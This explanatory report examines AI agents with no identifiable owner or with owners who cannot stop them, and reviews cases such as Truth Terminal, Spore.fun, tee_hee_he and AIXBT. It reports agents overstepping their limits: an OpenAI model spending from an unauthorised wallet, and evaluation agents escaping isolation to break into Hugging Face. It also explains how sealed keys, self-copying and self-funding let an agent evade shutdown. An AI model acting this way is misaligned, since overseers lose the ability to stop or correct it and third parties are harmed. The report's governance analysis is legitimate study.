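# AI agents with no identifiable owner or deployer

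## What counts as an AI agent with no identifiable owner or deployer?

An ownerless agent is an AI agent for which nobody is answerable, either because no one can locate the people who built, deployed or instructed it, or because those people no longer control it. It might trade cryptocurrency, post on social media and pay for its own computing with what it earns. Such agents are a problem for law because rules on AI oversight and shutdown assume there is a person who can be required to watch the system, report problems and switch it off if necessary. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, find the same assumption in the EU AI Act, the main US risk-management framework and the leading AI companies' own policies. The assumption can fail because there is nobody to hold to account or because the person held to account cannot stop the agent, and a remedy for one of these problems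 may not help with the other.

### Terms

People use the word "agent" for a lot of software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings (by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in automated commerce, gives a narrower definition for agents that handle money. An autonomous financial agent runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), keeps financial assets over time, plans and makes transactions without a human approving each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and chatbots that only give advice. It also excludes the programs in some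 of the best-known legal cases about software that nobody could switch off, because those programs have no AI in them.

The model inside an agent may be open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters (the numbers that make it work) and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot recall those copies, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut a customer off.

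A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers maintain together, so that no single operator can rewrite it. A cryptocurrency wallet is an address on that ledger and a private key, the secret number that lets its holder spend the funds there. The network checks the key but not the holder's identity, so software can hold a wallet even though it could not open a bank account. Whoever holds the key can spend the money, with or without a right to it. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model, asked to update a crypto trading app, paid the fees for a test from a funded wallet it had no authorisation to use, as Grigera Naón reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). The tokens came from a test network and were worth almost nothing, but a wallet holding valuable tokens works the same way.

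A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It runs as written, and unless its author built in a way to change it, the author has no more control over it than anyone else. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency pegged to a currency such as the dollar, usually through a company that holds reserves against it. That company can often freeze the coins. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Circle and Tether, two large issuers, do so at the request of sanctions authorities. Ether, the native currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has no issuer that can freeze it.

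A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. Hu and Fangting explain in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) that if an agent generates its private key inside an enclave, nobody can extract the key or sign in the agent's place, not even the person who deployed the agent. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that governs shared funds or software by token votes recorded on a blockchain.

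Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The ordinary word "user" also covers hobbyists, whom the definition of deployer leaves out. None of these terms quite fits someone who starts an agent and then abandons it, so this report uses "launcher" for the person or group that first set the agent running, whether or not they still control it. The company that published the underlying model is usually easy to find, but publishing the model does not by itself make the company the provider of an agent that a stranger built from the model's files.

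### How an agent comes to have no responsible person

The simplest way for an agent to have no identifiable owner is for someone to launch it under a false name. That person pays for computing in cryptocurrency, starts the agent from a wallet with no name attached, and never comes forward. Bitcoin was also launched under a pseudonym, Satoshi Nakamoto. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect some developers to release agents in the same spirit, as open-ended experiments that are hard to trace to a builder. The means clearly exist, but a confirmed case is harder to find, since confirming one would require a serious search that failed to identify the launcher. Hu and Rong illustrate the extreme form with a composite rather than a named agent.

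An agent can be abandoned even if records show who launched it. Its operator may lose interest while it still earns enough to cover its bills. An owner's death or the loss of the keys has much the same effect. Hu and Fangting point out that keys do not expire and that nothing on a blockchain distinguishes a dead owner from an inactive one. On their account, an agent on a blockchain can only go bankrupt, meaning that it freezes when its wallet can no longer pay for the next transaction and restarts if anyone adds funds, even decades later. Nobody monitors or corrects it, so its behaviour may drift far from what its owner wanted. An heir may have a good legal claim to the agent but no key with which to control it.

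This is all speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and an AI agent that outlives its owner in this way remains hypothetical. Their scenario of a DAO whose members stop voting while its agent keeps running is also hypothetical, but voter apathy is already widespread, and Allen and colleagues list it among the well-documented weaknesses of DAOs.

Deliberate surrender of control is the case most likely to have happened already. The launcher builds the agent so that nobody, including the launcher, can override it. Hu and Rong's example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and breed successors. They write that the original deployers cannot inspect the agents, seize their funds or stop them from running. That description rests largely on their own earlier study of the system, so independent confirmation would be useful. More launches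 of this kind may follow. A writer in the newsletter Hyperdimensional reports having met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of ownerless agents, either as performance art or because they believe that mere computation cannot be unsafe.

Qu and colleagues are more cautious about what exists today. They sort agents into four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on a particular host, who can disable it however much money it has. At the third, the agent copies itself to new machines faster than others can take the copies down. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own tools and strategies as conditions change. No agent had reached the fourth level when they wrote in April 2026. They count Spore.fun as a partial case, because most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually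 the sale of novelty tokens, which a platform can cut off by changing its policy.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Qu and colleagues measure self-sufficiency, while Hu and Rong ask who has control. A fragile agent can have nobody in charge of it, and an agent that pays all its own bills can still have an owner who watches it and can shut it down.

The remaining way for an agent to end up without an owner is to escape from one. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 public reports, from January 2025 to September 2026, of agents that acted or tried to act outside the limits their operators had set. In 20 of the 22, the surrounding system let the forbidden action take effect. But exceeding limits falls far short of escaping an owner, and the prominent cases involve known developers' models in tests.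 The audit could also easily miss an ownerless agent. Bouke included only incidents with a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an evaluator or a government body, and an agent that nobody owns has no developer to write one.

Allen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was "out of reach" for an agent to set itself up on outside machines, but they relied on an earlier test, in which models completed many of the component steps and had the most trouble with identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since that test, so it doesn't establish a limit on current ones. Still, in none of the documented incidents did an agent copy its own weights to outside machines and keep running without its developer.

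### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

Hu and Rong call it an accountability gap when no one can be identified to hold responsible for the agent, and an incapacitation gap when a responsible person may be known but acting against that person does not stop the agent. Philosophers had already described a "responsibility gap", in which the people involved with a machine lacked the knowledge or control that blame requires. Hu and Rong regard their accountability gap as more radical because there may be no human to assess.

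Their argument depends on what they call normative address, which means governing by telling someone what to do. Licences and safety assessments work this way, as do fines and prison. For any of them to succeed, an authority must have jurisdiction and be able to identify the addressee and detect whether the addressee complies. The addressee must also be able to respond, including by changing the system. In an accountability gap there is no addressee, whereas in an incapacitation gap the addressee exists and may be entirely willing to help, but cannot change how the system behaves.

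| | An order to the responsible person would stop the system | An order to the responsible person would not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is known** | Neither gap. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 | Incapacitation gap. Tornado Cash, a program for mixing cryptocurrency (not an AI agent), which ran on after a court sentenced its co-founder to prison |
| **The person is unknown** | Accountability gap. An agent on an ordinary rented server, whose launcher used a false name but kept the password | Both gaps. An agent launched under a pseudonym, with an open-weight model, keys sealed in an enclave and no override |

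For cases in the table's bottom row, the question is what the launcher could do if found. Requiring every agent to have a named human owner would be only a partial remedy, because it would move cases from the bottom row to the top without changing their column.

Hu and Rong hold that either gap is enough to defeat governance by normative address. That seems right for orders to the person responsible for the agent, but too strong for orders in general. An agent depends on other people for electricity, computing and somewhere to spend its money. Authorities can restrict the agent if they can identify one of these suppliers and order it to refuse service. Hu and Rong themselves cite research finding that sanctions sharply reduced traffic through Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied, even though the program itself stayed intact. An incapacitation gap therefore does not make an agent unstoppable.

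### A rogue agent with a known owner

An agent can do serious damage and still have an identifiable owner. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, inside an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to the company's technical report, on 8 July agents began exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, which got them online. They found leaked credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated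 on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

For several days, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but left open whether the underlying model was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI staff did not find evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents until 20 July, and the two companies then matched the stolen credentials. The lack of an identifiable owner can therefore be temporary, lasting only until someone compares the right records.

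Once OpenAI knew, it halted the evaluations and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models chiefly responsible and locked away their weights, though one overlooked version turned up on 29 July. OpenAI could do this because the models had run on its computers throughout. The agents had placed code elsewhere, including a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, but the models writing those commands ran on OpenAI's hardware. The Hyperdimensional essay aptly describes the agents as rogue but not sovereign, since as a last resort somebody could have walked up to the machines and unplugged them.

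An owner with that power may still be slow to use it. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had traced suspicious network activity to an earlier run of the same evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.

### The sample agent

The harder legal questions arise in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, and an invented case, the sample agent, makes them easier to test. A person known only by a pseudonym launched the agent and has since vanished. It runs an open-weight model in a secure enclave on rented computers, and its private keys are inside the enclave. Its wallet holds $600,000 in a stablecoin and $400,000 in ether. It promotes a token that 3,000 people now hold, and its claims about the token are false.

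Several parties besides the launcher are connected to the sample agent in different ways. The model's developer is probably a well-known company, but it cannot recall the copy the agent uses. The owner of the rented machine may be able to switch it off, but not to read the keys. The stablecoin's issuer can probably freeze the $600,000, but the ether has no issuer that could freeze it. Some of the 3,000 token holders, who may have lost money because of the false claims, would like someone they can sue.

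## How can an agent keep running when nobody is in charge of it?

An agent keeps running as long as it can pay its suppliers and none of them refuses to serve it. It needs a model, a machine to run the model on, software that gives the model its instructions and tools, an identity that others will deal with, and money. It does not need an owner, and if somebody with the right to overrule it disappears, the agent keeps running.

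### What an agent needs, and who can refuse it

Hu and Rong sort the technology behind an agent into six layers: the model's weights (its parameters), training, computing, the "harness", identity and ownership. The harness is the software that sets the model's instructions, memory, permissions and tools. They group money with identity and ownership. Each layer can range from control by a named party to control by nobody. The table follows their ranges, and its last column applies them to the sample agent.

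| | Most controllable | Least controllable | Who can refuse the sample agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | A company runs the model on its own computers | Anyone can download, modify and pass on the weights | Nobody, now that it has a copy |
| **Training** | One company's computers | Strangers' machines, working together over the internet | Nobody, since the model already exists |
| **Computing** | A cloud company with named customers | A marketplace where anyone can rent out a machine, with the work sealed in enclaves | The owner of the rented machine |
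| **Harness** | A chatbot company sets the instructions and tools | Open-source software that anyone can change, or that changes itself | Nobody for the software, but each outside tool or platform has an operator |
| **Identity** | A named customer who has passed an identity check | No traceable person | Any service that insists on an identity check |
| **Money** | A company budget | The agent holds its own key and earns its own income | The stablecoin's issuer, and anyone the agent tries to pay |
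| **Ownership** | One person or company can change or stop the agent | No override exists | Nobody |

Hu and Rong argue that the layers compound, so an agent that is only partly decentralised at each layer can end up with no single point where anyone could control it. Their earlier paper, *Sovereign Agents* (2026), adds that although an agent inherits protection from every layer, it remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. An agent needs its model, its machine and its money all at once, and losing any of them is enough to stop it. A refusal to supply one therefore stops the agent unless it can find a replacement in time. An agent that can move can replace its machine fairly easily, but it can't so easily replace an account on a particular social network. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that attracted a fortune in cryptocurrency through its posts on X, could have lost its audience at any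 time if X had suspended it.

Modified versions of an open-weight model circulate within days of its release. The company Prime Intellect has trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a network of machines that anyone could join, and another group has built a 72-billion-parameter model with strangers over the public internet. Projects like these make it harder for governments to control which models exist, but training matters less to an agent that is already running, because a finished model runs without further training.

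Computing is the hardest layer to remove people from entirely, because every machine belongs to somebody. As a small-scale example, Hu and Rong describe a Mac Mini running a compressed 27-billion-parameter model, which no scheme for monitoring data centres would detect. Online marketplaces match people who have spare machines with people who want to rent them, with no contract between the two. If the work runs in an enclave, the machine's owner cannot tell what it is. The owner can unplug the machine at any time, but has no reason to do so until someone works out where the agent is running.

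### How an enclave keeps a key from the launcher

On an ordinary computer, whoever runs the machine can read a program's secrets, and a launcher who promises to forget a password can't prove they have. An enclave lets the launcher start an agent without ever learning its secrets. The launcher loads the agent's program into the enclave, where the program generates a random private key, computes the matching public address, and publishes only the address. Anyone, including the launcher, can then send money to that address, but no one outside the enclave can sign a payment from it unless the program releases the key or the enclave has a flaw.

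Outsiders can check this arrangement through remote attestation, in which the processor issues a signed certificate, called a quote, about what is running inside the enclave. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, an account of an experiment with an enclave made by Intel, lists the four most important fields:

- a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the whole software image and the settings it started with
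- data that the program itself supplies, such as its public key
- the hardware's configuration, including whether its firmware is a version known to be secure
- a chain of signatures leading back to the manufacturer.

If the source code is public, anyone can build the program from it, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the quote.

A match proves that a particular program is running on genuine hardware, but not that the program is safe or honest. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent with secret code can prove only that some program ran correctly, because the person checking cannot know what the hash stands for. They describe one remedy, in which a second AI inspects the code inside an enclave and publishes a score, but they leave open how well such audits would work against code written to deceive the auditor.

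Everyone who relies on a quote also trusts the chip's maker. Allen and colleagues say this trust assumes that the maker built the chip as promised and kept no copy of the private key, and that nobody has found a way to attack the hardware. A maker with a copy of the signing key could sign quotes for an enclave that was never sealed. Hu and Rong write that manufacturers cannot remotely enter enclaves they have engineered to be inaccessible. This is a fair description of the design, but it does not rule out flaws.

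The host has less access, but its power to turn the machine off is more useful. If the only copy of the wallet's key was on that machine, nobody can spend the money after the shutdown.

### The tee_hee_he experiment

Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and the crypto groups Teleport and Flashbots tried this with a bot called tee_hee_he, which had an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They wanted to prove that no human was writing the bot's posts. Nobody could prove that of Truth Terminal, because its creator also had access to its account. *truth of AI Agent*, a post by Phala, whose enclave software tee_hee_he used, dates the bot's launch to 29 October 2024.

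The wallet was easy to set up because the enclave could generate a key. An X account is harder to hand over because a former owner usually has several ways to get back in. The program in the enclave took over an existing account and its email address, set new passwords that no human saw, and disabled the other ways to regain access. It produced a quote containing the account's name only after completing these steps, so the quote was evidence that the handover had already happened. The bot then posted every 30 minutes.

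The developers kept some control. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to another AI. According to Nous Research, the wallet's key was never to leave the enclave. Because the bot ran on a single machine, the developers could also "simply pull the power plug" at any time. For the first week, they could stop the bot but could not correct it or delete its posts.

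The model ran outside the enclave. The bot sent its queries to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to AI models, and the developers had to trust OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. OpenRouter could have refused to serve the bot, and X could have suspended it, so the experiment did not produce an agent that nobody could stop. It did show that a launcher can verifiably give up an account for a fixed period.

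Money still came in. According to Phala, someone unconnected with the developers created a token in the bot's name about half an hour after they announced it.

A more recent experiment, described in Suzuki's *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), tied an agent even more tightly to its private key by computing all 416 weights of a tiny neural network from that key. A blockchain test network checked at each step that the weights still matched, so nobody could pass off a different neural network as the same agent. The cryptography could not keep the agent running, however. The agent ran for 2.36 days but had to be restarted twice from the host machine, and Suzuki acknowledges that whoever operates that machine can halt or seize it.

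### Two kinds of autonomy

Allen and colleagues distinguish two senses in which people call software autonomous. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on what the system perceives and learns, instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, while a smart contract like the one behind Tornado Cash has execution autonomy but no intelligence.

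A wallet automates an agent's payments, so a human doesn't have to approve each one. An ordinary payment company could do the same. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet also makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues disagree, because the wallet makes the agent neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down. They are right about the wallet itself, but money can buy things that do make an agent harder to shut down, such as a second machine.

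It is impractical to run a large model on a blockchain as a smart contract, although doing so would give an agent both kinds of autonomy. Allen and colleagues explain that all the computers that maintain a blockchain have to repeat every calculation, and a large model needs far too many. An agent can keep its money and some of its rules on a blockchain, but its model has to run on a machine that somebody owns. Tornado Cash did not have this weakness because its core program was on Ethereum.

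### The break-even condition

On the four-level scale of Qu and colleagues, an agent stops needing a sponsor at Level 2. That level begins when the agent controls its own funds and meets a break-even condition:

**expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries**

All the amounts cover the same period, such as a day. Inference is the cost of running the model. Tools are the fees for outside services, including other companies' models, and cloud is the rent for computers and storage. Transactions are the fees for moving cryptocurrency. Retries are the money spent on failed attempts.

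Qu and colleagues call a Level 2 agent's dependence on its host or account a choke point. A Level 3 agent removes that dependence by copying itself. A Level 4 agent can adapt, which matters when platforms change their rules or a source of income ends.

Suppose the sample agent has $1 million, earns $50 a day and spends $200 a day: $100 on inference, $50 on cloud, $20 each on tools and retries, and $10 on transactions. It falls $150 a day short of breaking even, so it does not reach Level 2. But if the $1 million keeps its value, the agent can run for about 6,667 days (1,000,000 ÷ 150), or a little over 18 years. With no income, it could run for 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

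A large endowment can therefore replace self-funding. The break-even condition tests whether an agent can keep running indefinitely, but an agent that will run out of money in 18 years is almost as much of a problem for the people dealing with it now. The endowment might even make the agent self-funding, since a return of about 5.5% a year on the $1 million would cover the shortfall. The agent would then break even through investment income, without earning any more from its work.

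The assumption of constant value is generous, though, because the price of ether swings widely and the stablecoin's issuer can probably freeze the other $600,000. With only its $400,000 of ether, the agent could last about 2,667 days, or a little over seven years, and half as long if ether lost half its value. It might also have trouble finding suppliers that accept ether, since Allen and colleagues note that the new systems for automated payments between machines run overwhelmingly on stablecoins.

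### Can agents earn enough?

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues conceded that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. In 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models have come out since.

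These are success rates, and an agent can complete a job and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues say that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the average value of a project as $632.60. If clients paid in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, Fable 5, with its 15.8% success rate, would earn about $100 per attempt. The testers let it spend up to $150 on each project, so it would make a profit only if it spent less than $100 on average. Opus 4.8 would earn about $53 per attempt, with a spending cap of $50. The best agent of 2025 would have earned about $16, with a cap of $30. By this rough estimate, agents went from clearly unprofitable to somewhere near break-even in less than a year.

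The estimate could easily be too high. A few expensive projects pull up the average, and at the median value of $200 Fable 5 would earn only about $32 per attempt. The calculation also assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. There is some support for this, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took human professionals longer. But the benchmark gives the agent a complete brief and excludes projects that need direct contact with a client, while a freelancer also has to find the work, agree what the client wants and get paid. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole digital job.

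However, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can pay its bills without mastering a whole profession. It only has to be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time, and it could turn down the kinds of job it usually fails. They cite one developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. That is a seventh of what the sample agent spends. But they also cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day. At that price, a blog like this might just support an agent.

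Benchmarks of honest work also don't measure what an agent could earn dishonestly. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may find that spam, phishing or other illegal work pays better, even if whoever launched it never intended this. They expect good alignment training to make that less likely but not to rule it out. The sample agent, which makes false claims about a token, may already be earning its $50 a day this way.

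Many agents that make money will probably have someone who wants a share. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent and its copies: each copy keeps its own earnings, all of them share a wallet with the developer, or each keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who shares a wallet with the agents can hold them back by emptying it. Even if the developer only collects a share, an investigator might be able to trace the payments.

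### Copying

Even an agent with money stops running if its only machine shuts down, so to outlast that machine it must be able to copy itself or move to another one. Models can already do part of this. Pan and colleagues, cited by Allen and colleagues, found that existing models could create a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. The older test of copying to outside machines is weak evidence about current models, because the length of task an agent can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to a METR finding that Allen and colleagues also cite.

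Agents are limited by company policy as well as by lack of skill. The main obstacle in that test was an identity check, which exists because a company has decided to deal only with people it can name. A better model does not change that policy, though it may be better at deceiving the company. Qu and colleagues think that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments can make self-sufficient agents rarer but cannot prevent them, because an agent can spread across several providers and countries.

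Copying also has drawbacks for the agent. A copy needs the agent's keys and memory as well as its program, and a key is hard to pass on if it sits in an enclave designed never to release it. Each copy also has its own bills. If the sample agent kept ten copies running, each losing $150 a day, its $1 million would last 667 days instead of 18 years.

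## What have token-trading agents shown so far?

The best-known agents with their own cryptocurrency were less independent than advertised, and a person or company could have stopped each one. People lost money through mistakes, theft and speculation, not because an agent had escaped everyone's control. Most of the money was in memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, with no business behind them and a price that depends on how many people want to buy them.

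Claims that an agent is autonomous deserve some suspicion in this market because they help sell tokens. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline of the first big case, an AI's apparent involvement gave buyers a reason to pick one memecoin out of millions. One way to test such a claim is to ask who approved the agent's payments, who ran its computer and who could change its instructions.

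### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal came out of an experiment by Andy Ayrey, the founder of a digital consultancy. He set up conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which produced, among other things, a mock religion based on an obscene internet image from the 1990s. Ayrey then trained an open-weight model, Llama 70B, on conversations with Claude. In June 2024 he gave the trained model an account on X, where it promoted the religion.

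The next month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. Ayrey had created and posted the bitcoin address, and Blockworks reported that Andreessen later acknowledged on a podcast that sending money to Truth Terminal was equivalent to sending it to Ayrey. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), however, describes the bot as having solicited and secured the money independently.

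Much larger sums came from a token called GOAT, named after the religion. Somebody launched it on 10 October 2024 through Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token. *Spore in the Wild* says that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, but this seems to be a mistake. Two weeks after the launch, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) said that an unknown person had created the token, and Hu and Rong's later paper, *Sovereign Agents*, credits the bot's supporters.

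The bot endorsed the GOAT token, and strangers sent it some. When the price reached $0.52, the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth $1 million, and people began calling the bot the first AI millionaire. The price later rose to $0.85, which made all the GOAT in existence worth almost $900 million. Hu and Rong put the peak total value at $1 billion.

Truth Terminal could not spend any of this. In a statement carried by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said he managed its wallet. Many people sent the bot messages meant to trick it into paying them. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey.

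Ayrey also helped decide what the bot published. According to Lazar, he filtered out racist posts and chose which posts by other people it would answer, and Blockworks says that he approved what it posted. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal wrote all its tweets. Both accounts can be true, because the model generated the text and Ayrey chose what to use. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview that calls him the bot's "human operator", he explained that he selected among branches of the model's output and steered it towards the more novel ones.

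Buyers cared a good deal about whether an AI was writing the posts. GOAT's price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing them, although language models make spelling mistakes too.

The bot's tokens appear to have legally belonged to Ayrey. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says that existing law treated them as his personal property. A wiki is a weak source for somebody's tax position, but Andreessen's remark also suggests this. The wiki also says that Ayrey set up the Truth Terminal Foundation to manage the bot's wallets, intellectual property and governance. The foundation did not give the bot the power to sign payments. In January 2025, according to the wiki, a private sale of some of the bot's Fartcoin, another memecoin, raised money to buy more GOAT.

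Ayrey and the bot received their tokens as gifts, but later buyers paid for theirs. Fartcoin, an idea from the same Claude conversations, was once worth more than $2 billion in total. *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026) reports that it later fell 92%. Buyers at the peak would have lost nearly all their money in an ordinary speculative crash.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, the enclave company, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024, aiming to create agents that no human directed. They billed it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent kept its keys in a secure enclave, issued a token through Pump.fun, promoted the token on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds.

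An agent could reproduce once its token's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000. That figure is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist, so an agent could reach that valuation while holding far less money itself. Its successors inherited its settings with random changes, for example to how often they posted. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, shut itself down.

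Hu and Rong studied the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, all but 946 of them replies. They also traced the agents' tokens and transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

The reproduction rule worked as designed. The original agent had two successors, called Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running. Only the original was still running, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet. The wallet's contents would cover about 570 days at the sample agent's costs of $200 a day, if the agent could sell them at the quoted price.

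The main predators were "snipers", traders and bots that watched the public wallets used to fund new agents. As soon as a new token appeared, they bought up the cheap initial supply, leaving little for ordinary buyers. According to the study, snipers wiped out "Generation 1" this way. "Generation 1" presumably refers to the first attempts to launch successors, since the original agent survived.

The developers responded with a patch that spread the money across seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had touched least. Legitimate buyers complained that this amounted to a scam announced in advance. A second patch launched candidates in stages, dropped any with suspicious buying, and published a token's address only once its buyers looked genuine.

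These deaths are weaker evidence that ownerless agents are fragile than they might seem. The agents died under a rule their designers chose, which was based on the market value of a token, not on whether the agent could pay its bills. Without that rule, an agent with an unpopular token could have kept running for as long as its money lasted.

In their 2026 papers, Hu and Rong claim that not even the deployers could stop the agents. This is also doubtful, because according to the 2025 study they rely on, the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will. The developers might have removed the switch since then, but the 2025 study can't be evidence of that.

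The earlier account is more believable. It draws on interviews with developers who had good reason to play up their agents' independence, and a kill switch makes the agents look less independent. The agents also ran on Phala's own network of enclaves, so the team that launched them was closely tied to their host. Spore.fun therefore looks like a weaker example of developers deliberately giving up control than the 2026 papers suggest.

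Other people also influenced the agents. Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025) report in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* that holders of a parent agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its successors. Even strangers could affect what an agent said, because it stored all the messages it received on X and drew on them later. Trolls found that the agent would start using an insult if they repeated it often enough. X could also suspend the agents' accounts, and it required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools.

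The agents Adam and Eve provided the most striking apparent evidence of independence. They had identical code, but after about two weeks Adam posted against human involvement in designing its successors, while Eve posted in favor of it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' different memories and the randomness in a language model's output, not to intention. A human, Tong, then wrote the contrasting rules for the two family lines, influenced by the agents' posts.

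Some people made large gains from the tokens. Hu and Rong infer that others lost money, especially when memecoin prices slumped, but they do not measure the losses.

### Luna and AIXBT

Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents with tokens attached, introduced Luna in October 2024. Luna was a virtual pop star that posted on X and tipped its followers in its own token. Virtuals promoted it as an agent in control of its own wallet.

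Chaffer and colleagues quote Luna telling other agents on X that decentralised AI with no central authority sounded "like a recipe for chaos". They relied on public material, which can show that an account produced fluent replies but not whether anyone at the company reviewed them. The claim about the wallet has the same problem. Luna may well have chosen whom to tip, but it did so using software that Virtuals supplied. The company could change Luna's instructions or turn Luna off unless it had locked itself out, as the developers of tee_hee_he did for a week.

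Luna did not become famous for any single theft or mistake, and most of the money at risk belonged to people who bought its token. Such tokens have generally done badly. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, most tokens tied to particular applications were worth less than $1 million in total by May 2026. Virtuals' own token made up about 90% of the market value of the 13 projects with listed tokens. The company behind the platform had outlasted most of the excitement about individual agents, which makes it an obvious choke point for those that still depend on it.

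AIXBT, another agent launched through Virtuals, posted commentary on the crypto market. In March 2025 an intruder got into the dashboard used to manage the agent and queued two replies that made it send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its developer, who used the pseudonym rxbt, said the intruder had not manipulated the AI itself. The developer moved the agent to new servers, replaced its keys and suspended access to the dashboard.

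The theft is good evidence that AIXBT had an operator. The dashboard let its user direct payments, so the intruder could take the funds without manipulating the agent or breaking any cryptography. Moving the agent to another server after the theft also required control over it. A pseudonym makes rxbt harder to sue than Ayrey or Virtuals, but rxbt was still running the agent and answering questions about it.

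### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde had more freedom to spend money than Truth Terminal. Lobstar Wilde's creator, Nik Pash, worked at OpenAI. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make no mistakes. Its goal was to reach $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash put less effort into guardrails than into giving the agent desires and a personality.

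Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply, and arranged for it to receive fees whenever people traded the token. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help, often with an insult.

Then a user on X wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent meant to send him tokens worth a little over $300 but sent all of the tokens it held, about 53 million.

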